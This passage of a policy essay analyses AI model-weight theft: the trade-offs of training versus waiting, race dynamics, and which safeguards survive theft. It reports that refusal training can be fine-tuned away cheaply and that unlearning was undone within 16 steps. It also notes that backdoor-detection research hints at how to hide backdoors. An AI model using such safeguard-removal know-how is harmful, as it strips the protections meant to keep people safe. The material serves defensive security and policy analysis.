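Waiting and training now are equally good when 0.3H = 30, where H is the harm a theft would do, so waiting is better if H is more than 100 units.

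| Harm from a theft | Train now | Wait | Never train | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 65 | 0 | Train now |
| 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 | Train now or wait |
| 250 | 0 | 45 | 0 | Wait |
| 700 | −180 | 0 | 0 | Wait or never train |
| 1,000 | −300 | −30 | 0 | Never train |

The result depends heavily on how much the delay reduces the chance of theft. If the chance fell only to 30 per cent, waiting would never be the best choice. The lab should then train at once if the harm would be below 250 units, and not at all if it would be higher. Waiting can be best only if it reduces the chance of theft by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit. Here it reduces the benefit by 30 per cent, so it has to bring the chance of theft below 28 per cent. A lab that pauses without a specific security project to finish probably won't achieve that.

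If there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival would soon cause the same harm anyway, only 40 per cent of H counts against training now, and waiting is better only if H is above 250.

Most of the harm would fall on other people, so a lab may choose differently from the rest of society. If it got the whole benefit but suffered only a tenth of the harm, it would start to prefer waiting only when H reached 1,000. At that point, according to the table, nobody should train the model at all. That is a reason to let a regulator, or a board with different interests, decide instead of the lab.

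### How far ahead can a copied lab get?

If somebody is copying a lab continuously, the lab cannot avoid this choice by getting so far ahead that it can safely stop later. Suppose an intruder needs one month to get each new result out of the lab, and the intruder's employers need two more to put it to use. Whatever the lab could do in March, they can do by June. If the lab doubles its speed, the difference in ability grows, but the intruder's employers are still three months behind.

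If the lab has ability A(t) at time t, and the thief needs L months to take and use its work, the thief's ability at time t is at least A(t − L). The lab's lead is therefore at most L months, and may be shorter because the thief can add its own research or steal from other labs too.

L has to include everything the thief needs, and some of that, such as chips, is hard to steal. A state with a tenth of the lab's chips can run only a tenth as many copies of a stolen model. If the lab uses its model as a workforce of researchers, the thief's workforce will be much smaller, so the thief will not really have caught up.

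The limit is a serious problem for any plan to get ahead and then use the lead to work on safety, like Anthropic's commitment to delay if it is clearly in front. Suppose a lab believes it is 18 months ahead and plans to stop for a year to make its model safe. If L is three months, the lab can stop for only that long before the thief catches up and can move ahead.

Better security makes L longer, which directly gives the lab more time for safety work. But the thief will use the fastest route. If stealing and using the weights takes three months, and stealing the recipe and training a model with it takes eight, perfect protection of the weights gains the lab five months. After that, the lab can gain more time only by protecting the recipe.

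The best-known formal model of an AI race suggests that a smaller lead makes everybody less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each choose a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and the chance of avoiding a disaster equals the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures how much it minds losing.

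When two teams know each other's abilities, the leader can choose a safety level no higher than its lead divided by e. If its lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5, it chooses 0.6. The other team could win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3, but that would be worth just under 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. It therefore has no reason to make the cut. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would do better by taking the risk. If spying reduces the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of a disaster rises from 40 to 80 per cent.

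Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's abilities, which spies help them do. Their model does not include spying, though, and it assumes a single race with a single winner. It gives a reason to expect that theft makes a race more dangerous, but the figure of 80 per cent does not measure the real risk.

### Safeguards that survive theft

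A lab that decides to train can treat each run as if it might end in a public release. Most of the safeguards on commercial models would not survive such a release. The programs that screen customers' questions and the model's answers run on the lab's servers, and a thief would run the model without them. Refusal training is part of the weights, but a thief can remove it with a little more training. Ladish describes how Palisade did this to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, for a few hundred dollars.

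Unlearning, which tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge after training, has not worked much better. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) undid the best unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Each step is one small update of the weights, so a thief could do the same with very little work.

It seems more promising to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents that could help with biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They next trained the models on biological-threat text, as a thief might. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected only after their initial training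 could withstand. The filtered models also did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects, and filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

A state could try harder than O'Brien and colleagues did in their attack. The thief in the compression experiment by Brown and colleagues used a billion tokens just to repair a damaged copy, over three times as many as that attack used. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a thief could give the model a search engine or a folder of papers. A state that wants biological weapons can also employ biologists. Filtering therefore protects better against terrorists who obtain a stolen model than against the state that stole it.

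Filters also miss some of the material they are meant to remove. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2025, filtering reduced a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent, so filtering cut the model's margin over chance by about a third. It had no significant effect on the useful abilities the researchers tested.

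Another method deals with dangerous documents that a filter has missed. During training, it pushes the knowledge from documents labelled dangerous into a chosen set of parameters, which the lab deletes afterwards. Knowledge from unlabelled documents on the same subject tends to end up in those parameters too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small model trained on Wikipedia, with ordinary biology standing in for dangerous knowledge. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as with a standard unlearning method. A lab could also keep the full version for a few vetted users, but it would then have to guard it as closely as an unfiltered model.

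None of these methods does much about hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A lab can filter hacking manuals out of the training data, but a model that is good at finding mistakes in code will also be good at finding the ones attackers use. A lab that trains an excellent programming model therefore has to accept that a thief could use it as an excellent hacker. The main safeguards are good security and the option of not training the model.

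A lab can find out what a thief could do with a model by trying it first. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High threshold, and the company took this into account when it decided to release the weights. Labs could run the same test on models they intend to keep secret. A state might train a model more skilfully than OpenAI's testers did, so a lab should leave a wide margin. The test also produces a model that may be the most dangerous file in the building, so the lab should run the test inside the weight enclave and delete the model afterwards.

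Labs own many more models than they sell. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, including one called Model 2 (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Keeping a model off the market prevents customers from misusing it, but intruders can still steal the file. They might even prefer an unreleased version, since the lab may not have trained it to refuse anything yet.

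Storing fewer copies of model weights reduces the risk of theft. If each of five copies had an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 23 per cent. With two copies it would be about 10 per cent. But investigators may need old versions to find out when somebody tampered with a model, and Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. An encrypted copy on a drive in a vault, with the key stored elsewhere, would mostly serve both purposes. Staff would have to remove the remaining copies from research servers, where old files tend to accumulate because nobody is sure whether a colleague still needs them.

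Some specialised models may not be worth building. Suppose a version trained to break into networks would give the lab 10 units of benefit by helping it test its own defences. If there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody steals it, and the theft would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 20 units, which leaves an expected net loss of 10. The lab might get most of the same benefit by giving its general model extra tools, which would leave no new weights to steal.

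### What to study first, and what to publish

Ideas are easier to steal than weights, so a lab should also ask what a rival would do with each research project's results. Some results would do little harm if a rival had them, and some would make the rival's models safer.

| Research | What a thief gains | What publishing it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden aims or backdoors in models | Mostly a safer model | Safer models elsewhere, but also hints on how to hide a backdoor |
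| Protecting chips and servers | Better protection for its own secrets | Better protection for other labs |
| Cheaper training | Faster progress | Faster progress for developers who have no spies |
| Designing pathogens or automating attacks | A weapon | A weapon for groups too weak to steal one |

A lab that expected everything to be stolen would start with the work in the first two rows. It could also protect this work less strictly, which would spare its safety researchers some of the delays that compartments cause. If a thief is going to run the lab's model, it would even help for the thief to have the lab's instructions for monitoring it.

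Projects labelled "safety" can belong in different rows. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came largely out of safety research on making models do what people want, but it also made them good enough to sell as chatbots, which sped up the whole industry. Researchers with a choice of projects might prefer a method that detects bad behaviour to one that also makes the model more capable, at least until the lab is more secure.

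Secrecy loses part of its value if spies already have the secret. Suppose that publishing a safety method would prevent 20 units of harm at other labs, but would cause 50 units of harm by helping a foreign rival if the rival does not have the method yet. If the lab thinks there is a 28 per cent chance that the rival has already stolen it, the expected harm from publishing is 0.72 × 50, or 36 units, so the lab should keep the method secret. If the chance is 80 per cent, the expected harm is only 10 units, so the lab should publish. Publishing is the better choice whenever the chance is above 60 per cent.

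This argument does not apply to results that are dangerous no matter who has them. A foreign service may know how to exploit a flaw in a widely used cipher, but most criminals do not. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had good reason to announce the cryptographic weaknesses they had found without revealing their methods. Publication can also warn an intruder. If a lab suddenly publishes three secret methods from the same shared drive, whoever is reading that drive will guess that the lab has noticed the intrusion.

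Many people at the labs believe that any restraint would hand the lead to less careful developers. Karnofsky thinks that some companies not far behind the leaders would see one lab's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Anthropic argues in its policy that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Theft strengthens this argument in one respect, because if the best-guarded lab stops and a careless one builds the same model a few months later, that model will be easier to steal.

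The argument is much weaker if the less careful developer is the thief. A lab that races to stay ahead of such a rival does part of the rival's research for it, because every advance reaches the rival L months later. Pausing would slow them both, although the rival could continue its own research. Whether restraint helps depends on how much the rival relies on stolen work, which the lab usually doesn't know.

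Labs seem able to tolerate short pauses. By 1 September, two weeks after announcing its pause, OpenAI was describing the safeguards for Astra's release. A longer pause would be easier to defend if it applied to every American lab, because none would lose ground to the others. It would also leave a foreign thief with less new work to copy. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on how governments could influence the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it has decided not to.
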